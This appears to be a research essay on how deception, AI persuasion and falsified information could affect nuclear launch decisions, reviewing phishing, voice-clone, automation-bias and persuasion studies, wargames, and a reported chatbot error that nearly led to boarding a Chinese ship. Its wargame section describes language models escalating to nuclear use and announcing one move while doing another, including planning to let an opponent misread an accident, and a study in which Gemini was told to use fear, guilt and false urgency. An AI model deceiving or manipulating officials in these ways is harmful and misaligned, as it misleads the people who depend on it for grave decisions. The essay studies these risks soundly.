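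Ferguson told Government Executive's *Hooked by Hackers* (2006) that a cadet who sees a senior officer's name will click and "deal with the consequences later". That attitude is reasonable when the worst likely outcome is a computer virus. It would be easy to take towards a request to confirm a duty roster or reset a password, but much harder to take towards a launch order. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how an intruder might collect information from a nuclear unit than about how its crews would treat a launch order.

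West Point later repeated the test regularly. *Educating Students on Information Assurance through Immersion and Operational Leadership* (2020) reports that cadets' learning improved markedly once student security officers ran the exercise themselves. Route Fifty's *Education is best defense for targeted phishing, CISOs say* (2005) reports Ferguson's less optimistic view that educating and testing users had limited success. Dodge and Ferguson, in *Using Phishing for User Email Security Awareness*, point out that most security exercises use willing participants. People who have agreed to a test already half expect a trick, so the surprise emails probably gave more realistic results.

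Even excellent training may not stop a deceiver who needs only one person to make a mistake. If training had cut the click rate from 80% to 1%, and the cadets had decided independently, there would still have been a 99% chance that at least one of 512 cadets would click.

### Telling a cloned voice from a real one

Commercial software can now copy a voice from a short recording. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) used one such service to clone the voices of 220 American speakers, then tested the clones on 604 listeners in two experiments.

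In one experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The typical listener said yes every time when both clips were real recordings of one person, and 83% of the time when one was a clone. When the clips came from two different people with similar voices, the typical listener said yes 11% of the time, so listeners were not just agreeing with everything.

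The other 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They caught 61% of the clones but also called 33% of the real voices fake. A listener's suspicion is therefore weak evidence. If one call in a thousand came from a clone, a call that such a listener thought was fake would still have only about a two in a thousand chance of being one. An officer who was no better at this would also judge the real president's voice to be fake about one time in three, which would be a serious problem during a real attack.

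The task was probably harder than it would be in a command centre, because the listeners did not know the speakers and the clips averaged about five seconds. Accuracy rose with longer clips, and an officer who had often heard the president might do better still. The officer could also ask the caller a question and listen to how they answered, which the volunteers could not do. But the volunteers who judged whether voices were real or fake knew that some were synthetic, and an officer in an emergency might not think of that. The clones were also made with 2024 software.

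Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, used a more realistic setting, the opening seconds of a scam call. The 22 listeners heard 16 clips and correctly identified the voice as human or synthetic only 37.5% of the time. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. The score is suspiciously low, since guessing should get about half right. The study used only two human speakers and two synthetic voices, so one actor who read stiffly could have lowered the score. The result is consistent with Barrington and colleagues' finding that listening is unreliable, but it adds little about impersonating someone the listener knows, because the synthetic voices were generic and not copies of a particular person.

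People sometimes comply with a fake even after noticing it. Bhatti and colleagues cite earlier research in which people went along with telephone scams after saying they were suspicious. They also describe ViKing, a system that connects a language model to speech software and a telephone line. In controlled experiments, its automated callers got people to give away sensitive information "at substantial rates".

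Someone using a cloned voice would still have to pass the code check to give a launch order, so a clone would be more useful on calls that don't require a code, such as a supposed minister ringing a president or a supposed colleague asking a technician for help.

### Trusting a machine's wrong answer

A falsified warning might involve no conversation, only a computer's assessment that an officer must decide whether to believe. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) studied automation bias in a military setting by testing 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.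 People who knew least about AI were the most inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and this bias levelled off among people who knew more.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, everyone had enough information to check the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong in these rounds, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8% of cases, compared with 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as skill in the practice rounds.

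The cadets' advantage may come from their training, but the experiment cannot show that, because they also scored better in practice, knew more about AI and took the test three years later than the public. Kahn and colleagues adjust for the first two differences but not the gap in time, which they argue should not matter much because the task does not depend on knowing about technology.

Both groups also appeared to reject correct advice in about 45% of trials, though that figure is probably too high. The number of trials is about what one would expect if the figure covered every easy round with AI advice, including those in which the person already agreed with the AI and kept a correct answer, which isn't rejecting advice. A better example of the danger of rejecting correct advice is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Kahn and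 colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress.

An 8% error rate is encouraging, but warning officers would face a harder task. The cadets made their own judgment before they saw the advice, whereas an officer whose screen shows the computer's conclusion first has no earlier answer to defend. The cadets could also check the aircraft against a printed guide, while an officer may have no separate access to the raw data.

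Reliability makes the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. In the experiment, the advice was wrong about half the time. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they learned that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training". A warning system is likely to have that reputation too. In 1979, NORAD held more than 1,600 conferences about possible threats and other events, which gave its officers regular practice in doubting their system. If better software removed most of those minor alarms, the officers might become easier to deceive with a major one.

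### Changing minds in conversation

A 2023 review of experiments found that AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people, and an automated debating system described in 2021 could not match professional debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) cite both results in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, but report that AI was more persuasive than expert humans in their own work. Their four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

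In the first three experiments, online volunteers rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human or AI. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject instead. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The best persuaders in most of the human groups could win £1,000.

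| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | Chose the issues, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
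| AI held to human length and speed | None | About 10 |
| AI without limits | None | About 13 |

None of the 275 people whom Hackenburg and colleagues assessed individually in the first two experiments did better than the AI. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to a similar length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12, and the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely across all the groups.

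False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and volunteers who encountered more of the false ones were barely more likely to feel that the persuader had made things up. An official arguing with such a system cannot count on noticing its false claims.

Time is a serious obstacle to using this kind of persuasion on a president during an attack warning. Six replies of 294 words each total nearly 1,800 words, which most people would need about seven minutes to read. According to Blair, a president would have six minutes or less to decide, and the briefing could be as short as 30 seconds. An AI would also lose much of its speed advantage on the telephone, because synthetic voices talk about as fast as people do. It is better suited to the weeks before a warning, when an official is forming a view of what the other side intends.

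The effect fades, but it may last through a crisis. Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their volunteers in September 2026, between five and ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A crisis might last a fortnight, and the researchers didn't measure the effect between the first day and the fifth month. They also didn't test whether repeated conversations would sustain it.

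The AI in these experiments was told to persuade people with information. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, looked at manipulation, which it defines as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason. In nine experiments, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Two-thirds discussed it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was secretly told to favour one option. In half of those conversations the model was also told to use tactics such as fear, guilt and false urgency, and in the other half it was told not to deceive. The remaining third of participants read cards that favoured one side, which makes this a tougher comparison than a chat about a neutral subject would be.

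In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30% of its replies when instructed to, and in 9% when not. Both versions changed minds more often than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. With investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening views people already held. With health supplements, it was the only version that reversed preferences more often than the cards did. Manipulative tactics evidently help sometimes, but an AI that uses more of them does not reliably persuade more people.

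Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in almost every comparison. Most other research on AI persuasion has used Western volunteers, so it is a poor guide to how officials in Islamabad, Delhi or Beijing would respond.

### From an opinion to an act

In the British trials, 48% of the people who began by opposing a policy ended up supporting it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various human groups. Just over half of those who talked to the AI still did not support the policy, even though agreeing only meant moving a slider and they had nothing to lose by it.

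Getting people to give away money is a slightly harder test of persuasion. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, volunteers could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average gift by 21p and the canvassers by 7p. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what people gave.

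Akbulut and colleagues found that changing people's opinions did not always change what they did with their money. Gemini changed people's views on public policy but did not significantly increase their donations to a related cause. It changed some preferences about supplements but did not get more people to give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. Only the conversations about investment affected both opinions and the use of money, and in those conversations people were staking the money in the hope of a profit. Hackenburg's group had earlier found that AI's effects on attitudes and on actions can be unrelated, and that the fact-heavy style that works best on opinions is less effective at getting people to take political action.

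A person may give away a password or an authentication code without changing any opinion, and may think they are following procedure. The West Point cadets only had to believe that a colonel wanted them to click. Deceivers can therefore get information from people who would never knowingly help them, and their success depends more on whether the request looks routine than on how good the argument is.

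Nobody has measured how easily people can be persuaded to commit a grave and irreversible act. Akbulut and colleagues explain that experimenters cannot defend causing real harm, so even their study of harmful manipulation used small bonuses and invented products. Hofling's study of nurses came closest, since the overdose could have killed a patient if the drug had been real. But the nurses were carrying out what looked like a medical order, and many had not noticed the danger. Applying the 13-point shift on British policy or the 95% compliance in Hofling's wards to a missile crew would be a mistake.

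A launch is also unusual because crews train to carry it out. An ordinary person would need an extraordinary reason to kill thousands of people, whereas a launch officer has already agreed to do it if a valid order arrives. The gravity of the act should make officers look harder at anything irregular, but once they believe the order is genuine, they may need little further persuasion.

### What a colleague and a code change

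A colleague can supply a fact that the deceiver left out. In the 1977 hospital experiment, nurses could ask someone else about the dose, and anyone they asked knew Valium as well as they did. Talking to a colleague also takes time and breaks the deceiver's control over the conversation. Hackenburg's volunteers had no such help, since each faced the persuader's stream of claims alone. None of the large persuasion trials has tested two people who can talk privately before they answer, so there is no figure for how much that would reduce the AI's effect.

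The two-person rule requires a partner to act as well as advise. Suppose an AI could persuade one launch officer in a hundred to act without a valid order, a rate that may be far too high. If officers decided independently, it would persuade both members of a crew once in 10,000 attempts, and at least two of the five crews in a squadron about once in 10 million. An AI that can hold thousands of conversations at once is well suited to stealing a password, because it can contact hundreds of people and needs only one to make a mistake. That ability is much less useful when several particular people must agree.

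That calculation assumes the two officers judge independently, but they don't when both are judging the same false message. Rank could also weaken the check. West Point cadets learn to act on a colonel's email, and a junior officer whose partner is the crew commander might defer in the same way. A partner helps most when one officer is behaving strangely and the other can see it.

Argument has no effect on a fixed code. However many claims an AI made about why the order was urgent, the letters on the card would still fail to match. Persuasion can defeat this check only by getting people to skip the comparison or hand over the code. In other settings, Zardari's aides skipped the call-back, and people give passwords to strangers every day. In a launch crew, though, skipping the comparison would not be enough, because the officers also need an unlock code that they do not have.

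The code also gives an officer an easy way to refuse. An officer whose codes do not match only has to report the mismatch, whereas Hofling's nurses would have had to tell a doctor that they doubted his judgement. In 1995 Krackow and Blass studied how nurses responded to real orders they disagreed with, and JoVE links whether they obeyed to how responsible each nurse felt. An exact rule for when to refuse probably makes it easier for officers to do so without feeling personally responsible for defying a superior. If the code were stolen, the same rule would work against them, because a match would lead them to believe that somebody else was responsible.

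### A leader who needs nobody's consent

Almost none of this protects a president from persuasion, because the president can act alone. A persuader who changed the president's mind would not need to steal anything or deceive a crew. A president who became convinced that the country should strike first could then issue a valid order, whereas a missile officer with the same belief would probably end up talking to a doctor or a commander.

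Average effects are not much help in judging this risk, because a deceiver would care about a single person. A 13-point shift across thousands of people might come from small changes in nearly everyone or large changes in a few. In the British trials, the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller with people who already knew a lot about the issue (5.4 points) than with those who knew less (7.0 points). A president with years of intelligence briefings might therefore be harder to persuade than an online volunteer, though a president who is new to office or dislikes briefings might not be.

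Limited access to leaders is the best protection. A stranger cannot start a chat with a head of government, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that authentication and verification systems still control who can reach people on many platforms. An AI that a leader or the staff already use for summaries and drafts would not have to get past these barriers. It would also have a history of being useful, which the AI in these trials lacked. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only conversations between strangers and point out that messages from people we know can be unusually effective. It is an open question whether months of good advice would give an AI similar trust, but that trust may matter more here than how well the AI argues.

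A deceiver might be able to bring about a nuclear strike without arguing for one, by making a leader somewhat more certain that the other side was preparing to attack. In the worked example about two sensors, the same pair of alarms meant anything from a 1% to a 91% chance of attack, depending on how likely an attack and a deception had seemed beforehand. If a conversation changed those expectations, the harm would come later, when the alarms sounded and the president had only minutes to interpret them.

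Advisers can help a leader resist deception, as colleagues helped the nurses in 1977, if the leader asks them and they know something the deceiver has not supplied. Neither condition is guaranteed. Key advisers often missed the conference calls that Blair described, and no law obliges a president to wait for them. If the advisers had all prepared for the crisis with the same AI system, a president who consulted them might hear the same false claim several times and mistake it for independent agreement.

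## Simulated nuclear crises with human and AI players

The historical cases include no launch decision based on a faked warning, and the persuasion experiments involved only small stakes. In a simulation, players can be made to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, with doubtful information and limited time. *Evidence of the unthinkable*, a paper on running such games as experiments, quotes the British defence official Michael Quinlan as saying there are "no empirical data beyond 1945" about what happens once somebody uses nuclear weapons. Researchers can also run the same crisis many times and change one detail, but every player knows nobody will die.

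### A president with fifteen minutes

Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg (IFSH) built The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation named after the president's code card. The player is the American president. An alarm sounds, and a voice announces a national emergency and tells the player to follow a military officer (D'Agostino, 2022, *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons*). Warning systems report nuclear missiles on their way to the United States. The player has 15 minutes to respond and can choose among retaliatory strikes that would kill 5 million to 45 million people, according to the IFSH notice *15 Minutes to Save the World*. That is longer than any of the published estimates of a real president's decision time, though the 15 minutes may also cover the briefing.

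Weiner and Kütt collected data from Princeton students and from policy professionals in Washington from September to December 2021, according to Princeton SGS, the university's Program on Science and Global Security. Kütt said in The Guardian's *'15 minutes to save the world'* that most players chose one of the options that escalated the conflict and that very few chose not to respond. His description is too vague to compare with a figure like Hofling's 95%, but it is consistent with Blair's description of a process that pushes presidents towards launching. The researchers wrote in a Princeton SGS seminar announcement that their results "call into question" how far any president would meet the basic expectations of rational decision-making.

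Irrationality and deception are different problems. A rational player who believed the warning might still launch, and a confused one might fail to launch. Weiner told the Guardian about the pressure to decide despite uncertainty, but the remedy depends on what the players were uncertain about. Someone who suspects a false alarm and launches anyway needs more time or a believable option to wait, while someone who never considers a false alarm would not use the extra time to check. The best evidence on this is probably in the interviews that followed each session. Weiner and Kütt deposited transcripts of the interviews and of the players' actions in a public archive, for release in December 2025 (*Nuclear Biscuit*, 2025).

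The share of players who launched may also have depended on which options the designers offered. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), by the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues, describes how the presence of one option can make another, which people would otherwise reject, look attractive by comparison. A strike that kills 5 million people may seem restrained beside one that kills 45 million. Weiner and Kütt have written a manuscript with Slovic on how the set of choices affects decisions in a nuclear crisis (listed in Slovic's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, 2026). Real presidents also choose from a prepared list, so the same influence could be present in a real crisis.

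Global Zero, which campaigns for the abolition of nuclear weapons, helped design and pay for the simulation. Its involvement is a reason to want the transcripts as well as the summary, though it doesn't discredit the data. In January 2022 Weiner and Kütt showed the simulation to members of Congress from both parties and more than 30 senior staff, according to IFSH's *Virtual Reality Project "Nuclear Biscuit" on Capitol Hill*. Those were demonstrations, with no comparison group.

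### Teams that knew they might be hacked

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used a wargame, a structured game in which people act out a conflict, to study what happens when leaders have reason to distrust the nuclear command system. The game had 580 players. The researchers varied whether a team had a way to hack the enemy's nuclear command and whether its own command was open to attack. Jacquelyn Schneider told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that she generally puts players in groups of four to six, with roles such as head of state and finance minister, and lets them argue about what to do.

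Schneider and colleagues found no immediate incentive for vulnerable teams to strike early, although one theory had predicted that they would, for fear of losing the ability to strike at all. They saw a greater danger in teams that were overconfident about their own hacking tools, because that confidence encouraged more aggressive attacks on the enemy's forces. As a secondary effect, vulnerability encouraged teams to automate part of the launch process or give subordinates advance authority to launch.

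The secondary effect is more worrying for deception. If a government gives more commanders the authority to launch, a deceiver has more people to target, any of whom could launch an attack because of a false belief. Automation removes people who might have doubted the warning. A sensible response to the fear that hackers will block a government's orders could therefore weaken its protection against hackers who falsify its information.

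The players didn't rush to strike first, which is good news, but they faced a different situation from a faked warning. They learned from their briefing that a vulnerability existed, whereas the victim of a successful deception gets no such briefing and sees what looks like an ordinary, trustworthy screen. A team worried about losing contact with its missiles can also wait to see whether the enemy attacks, but a team whose screen shows 200 incoming missiles thinks the attack has already begun. A later paper by Schneider (2026) on how network structure affects nuclear risk treats cyberattacks that exploit trust separately from the dangers of centralised or complex networks.

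### How Payne counted nuclear use

In February 2026, news reports said that AI models had used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated wars. The figure comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), which had not been peer reviewed when it appeared. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran 21 games in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played against one another and against themselves. Each model led one of two fictional nuclear powers based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

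Every turn, the model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose its actual move. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. The side that chose the more aggressive option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

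Payne gave each option a number that the models could not see. A limited nuclear strike on a military target is 450, and a game counts as "tactical nuclear use" if either side reached 450 or higher. But two of the options above 450 are threats. Option 850 means targeting major cities and demanding surrender, and 950 means preparing a strategic strike as a last warning. A game would therefore count as nuclear use even if a model jumped from conventional war to threatening cities and neither side fired a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions that three times in the tournament a state made a strategic threat without the full consequences of nuclear war. If those were three separate games in which nobody ever fired, the number of games with nuclear use would fall from 20 of 21 to 17, or 81%.

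Accidents also make the count harder to interpret. Whenever a model chose an option at the nuclear level, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the simulation would escalate the action by one to three steps. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, but both times it had chosen a lower option and an accident escalated it. Payne's totals include those two wars, so they count some outcomes the models didn't choose. Accidents could also have turned threats into strikes in other games.

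Journalists and the university have reported the same result with different numbers and meanings. King's College London's headline, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the figure to signalling, such as announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. In the paper, at least one side did this in every game, and both sides did in 95%. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts tactical use at about 75%. This is close to the share found by counting each model's appearances separately, since 32 of the 42 reached the threshold for tactical use. The only game in which neither side reached it was GPT-5.2 against itself, which ran for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

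| Model | Reached "tactical use" (450+) | Reached strategic threats (850+) | Reached all-out war | Did what it announced | Went further | Did less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 72% | 18% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7%, by choice | 50% | 24% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, by accident | 75% | 10% | 15% |

The first three columns of percentages are shares of each model's 14 appearances, and the last three are shares of its moves.

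Even with these corrections, the models used nuclear weapons far more readily than any government has since 1945. None of them chose any of the eight options for making concessions. The rules partly explain this, since the more aggressive move gained territory and no player had a population to lose. GPT-5.2 was the most cautious model in the open-ended games and lost all four it played against the other two models.

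### A deadline and an invented attack

GPT-5.2's caution depended on having time. It reached the nuclear-use threshold in 17% of its appearances in open-ended games and in all of its appearances in games with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different stakes. But he reports that in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 held back even when it was told that survival required striking first. A false warning also creates a deadline, so a model that advises calmly in ordinary conditions could advise differently during a false warning.

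One scenario comes close to a test of false warning. The briefing said the model's intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that the opponent was about to launch a massive nuclear attack, and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Both sides apparently received the same text, so each was warned of an attack the other had not chosen to make. Claude, playing against Gemini, began by returning its forces to their starting positions. It reasoned that another part of its briefing rated the intelligence as only moderate, with significant gaps, and that acting on a mistake could start the war it was trying to prevent.

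Gemini, playing against GPT-5.2, chose all-out war by the fourth turn because "the window for preemptive action is closing". It seems to have been playing the same country as Claude, so it would have had the same caveat about the intelligence. But according to Gemini's reasoning, its opponent had already started using nuclear weapons in small steps. Although the attack in the briefing was invented, the two sides' fear of it had partly brought it about. A deceiver who convinced each of two governments that the other was about to strike might not need to fake anything else.

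These are a few games between models, so they can't show how often a human leader would make either choice. The briefing also presented waiting as certain destruction. An American president has submarines that would survive an attack, and so has a much better reason to wait than Claude had.

### Announcing one thing and doing another

Payne reports that the models used deception without being told to. Claude, for example, did what it had announced 84% of the time at low levels of conflict. For moves at the middle of the scale, where nuclear use begins, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Payne reads this as a strategy of building trust when the stakes were low and exploiting it when they were high.

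Some of this pattern comes from the way he measured it. He counted an action as matching the announcement if the two were within 50 points. The low steps are close together, so a model could announce a formal diplomatic protest, send troops across the border instead, and still score a match. Most of the nuclear steps are 75 to 150 points apart, so missing by one step counts as a mismatch. He also grouped moves by how aggressive they turned out to be, which adds to the effect because an unusually aggressive move is more likely to exceed its announcement. Neither point explains some very large gaps between what Claude announced and what it did. In one game it announced that it would move nuclear weapons forward and then threatened the enemy's cities.

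Payne's main example of a surprise attack involved less deception than it seems to. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for many turns, and on one of them it announced a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional attack. Near the deadline, it launched a nuclear campaign that destroyed Gemini's position. GPT-5.2 had announced exactly the action it chose on that turn, and an accident escalated it to all-out war. Gemini suffered because the earlier bluffs had led it to ignore GPT-5.2's warnings.

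According to Payne's detailed description of a turn, neither side saw the other's announcement until both had moved. A false announcement therefore couldn't mislead the opponent that turn. The opponent would read it alongside the action that contradicted it, so it could only affect the speaker's reputation. A caller who lies to a duty officer has a much easier task, because the officer has to respond before learning the truth.

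The accidents gave the models a better opportunity to deceive. Only the side that had an accident knew the escalation was unintended, and it could say so publicly or keep quiet. In several games Claude noted that its opponent did not know this, and planned to let it believe the accident was part of a deliberate strategy. An AI that behaved this way in a real crisis could deceive people without fabricating a warning, by leaving them with the wrong explanation for a real malfunction.

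These results are reasonable evidence that models will mislead an opponent when a game rewards it. But players had to submit an announcement and an action separately, which made it fairly obvious that the two could differ. The opponents were other models reading a text summary, and Claude's rivals failed to adjust to its habits even though they could see the record. Human officers might do better or worse. Newer models have since replaced all three, as Payne expected.

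### Whether models can stand in for people

If language models behaved like officials, researchers could test thousands of deceptions on them without human players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) compared models with human experts in a two-move wargame about a conflict between the United States and China. Models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest, in ways that depended on the model.

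How aggressive the models were also depended on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or simply state what a team would do. In the simulated discussions, the players hardly interacted. The models also could not reflect the players' backgrounds and personal preferences, which is a serious failing in a nuclear simulation because a president's character may matter more than the average response. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* cites work showing that people who favour harsh policies at home, such as the death penalty, are also more likely to support using nuclear weapons.

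Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, conclude that games between models provide data about models, not people. They find Payne's study useful as a study of what he calls "machine psychology". They suspect that models escalate because of their training data. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, much less has been written on how to end a nuclear crisis or accept defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Officials' private doubts seldom get into the training data. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a model on different texts, and Payne's scoring rules are a simpler explanation for at least some of the aggression.

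Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. A model's habits could then reach a leader through the staff. His results don't show whether the staff would accept the advice, and the work on automation bias suggests that this would depend on how easily they could check it.

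### Testing the deception itself

None of these studies showed a false warning or a forged message to the people whose job is to catch it. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more experimental wargames on how AI influences real people's decisions, and says governments should fund them now, while there is still time to change policy. A wargame that tests deception would need trained warning officers, command-centre staff and advisers as players, working in their usual teams with their normal checks.

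Some sessions would contain falsified data or messages. Others would contain an ordinary malfunction, an attack that is real within the simulation, or nothing unusual. Without this mixture, a team could catch every fake by dismissing every warning, a strategy that would also miss every real attack. Most sessions should be uneventful, so that officers don't arrive expecting an attack.

Researchers could then randomly assign teams to work with or without an AI adviser, a second source of data, or time to call somebody back. This would show which check stopped the deception, whereas the historical cases can only suggest it. Panda and Reddie propose using language models to write the updates that players receive during a game, because the models can produce a lot of consistent material quickly. The same ability would let a test include an AI that, unlike a prepared script, adjusts its story when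 officers ask questions.

Such a test could itself cause a false alarm, since test or exercise material set off both the NORAD alarm of 1979 and the Hawaii alert. Convincing false warnings would have to stay on equipment not connected to the real network. A government that ran the test would have good reason to keep the results secret, since they would show which deceptions work.

Even a large study would leave sizeable uncertainty. If 580 players formed 116 teams of five, and every team faced a single fake and caught it, the result would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 2.5%. A deceiver able to try repeatedly could still succeed even if the failure rate were lower than that.

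## Incidents in which AI-made falsehoods reached officials

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report wrongly claimed that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An AI chatbot had made the mistake, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026). The story rests on unnamed sources, and it involves neither deliberate deception nor a nuclear launch. It is still the closest public example of an AI-made falsehood leading one nuclear state towards using force against another.

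### The report on the Chinese ship

The error began with information about the ship's cargo list from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about it. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. CNN could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The difference may be small, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

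The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Commanders treated it as accurate and began planning to intercept the ship. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* cites four sources who described the planning, two of whom said armed personnel were preparing to board. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and discovered that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

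The report seemed authoritative largely because of where it came from and how it looked. A real analyst had sent it through the usual channels, and The Maritime Executive describes it as "formatted like any other". Checking the sender's identity would have found nothing wrong, just as radio stations in 1971 could not tell from the correct code word that there was no emergency. The report also apparently had no label identifying its conclusion as a chatbot's, since officials had to discover this for themselves.

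Mixing public and secret sources may have made the finding look better supported than it was. Two kinds of intelligence that agree are normally stronger evidence than one, but here both had passed through the same chatbot, so a single mistake could affect how both were read. An officer who saw only the finished report could not have told whether the sources really agreed.

Events at the time also made the claim easier to believe. Morgan (2026), in *Suspected Chemical Shipments From China to Iran Raise Concerns*, describes several Iranian-operated ships that left a Chinese port in the weeks around the start of the war, probably carrying a chemical used to make missile fuel. Nobody has publicly connected those shipments to the false report, and missile fuel is not a nuclear component. Still, an officer who knew about them would have had less reason to be surprised by a suspicious cargo from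 China.

### A check that worked late

*Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* (2026), from the Argentine newspaper Perfil, says officials found the error when they reviewed the original data behind the report and noticed inconsistencies. Officers exposed NORAD's simulated attack of November 1979 in much the same way, but faster, because they already had the direct sensor data. In 2026, the report circulated through the military and prompted an operation before officials caught the mistake.

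No public account explains why the officials reviewed the evidence. If a review is required before any boarding, the system worked as intended, though late, but if someone was merely curious, the next false report might get through. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that nobody has disclosed what verification took place before the report reached the boarding force.

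A late check was good enough because a commander can recall aircraft and a boarding party, but it would not be good enough for a missile launch. A president responding to an attack warning would also have only minutes to ask how an intelligence report had been put together, and the briefing officer might not know. But while a claim about cargo can rest on one analyst's work, missiles in flight should show up on several sensors that the analyst doesn't control, so a false report of this kind could not have started a nuclear launch by itself.

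The falsehood could have made a later warning more believable. A mistaken report that an enemy was dispersing its missiles or moving its leaders to bunkers would count as strategic intelligence. According to Blair, NORAD once gave such intelligence the same weight as data from satellites and radars. Whether NORAD still does is not public.

A deliberate deceiver could have made the officials' check less useful by planting a false manifest or false communications for the Americans to intercept, because the original data would then have supported the report. Officials would have needed evidence the deceiver could not have faked, such as an inspection of the ship, but that was the operation they were still deciding on. Checking the original data would still have exposed the falsehood if the deceiver had tampered only with the chatbot's answer.

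### What officials have said since

The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. It did not respond to CNN before publication, and Central Command, which is responsible for US forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to questions about the story, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A defence official later gave the same statement to several outlets, including The Daily Beast for its article *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*. The official would not discuss "specific intelligence reports" or "alleged operational planning", but said the department was committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". On the day the story appeared, President Trump barred CNN and two other outlets from the White House, accusing them of constant false reporting. He did not say whether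 the ban was related to this story, according to Infobae's *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia tras artículo de plan militar* (2026).

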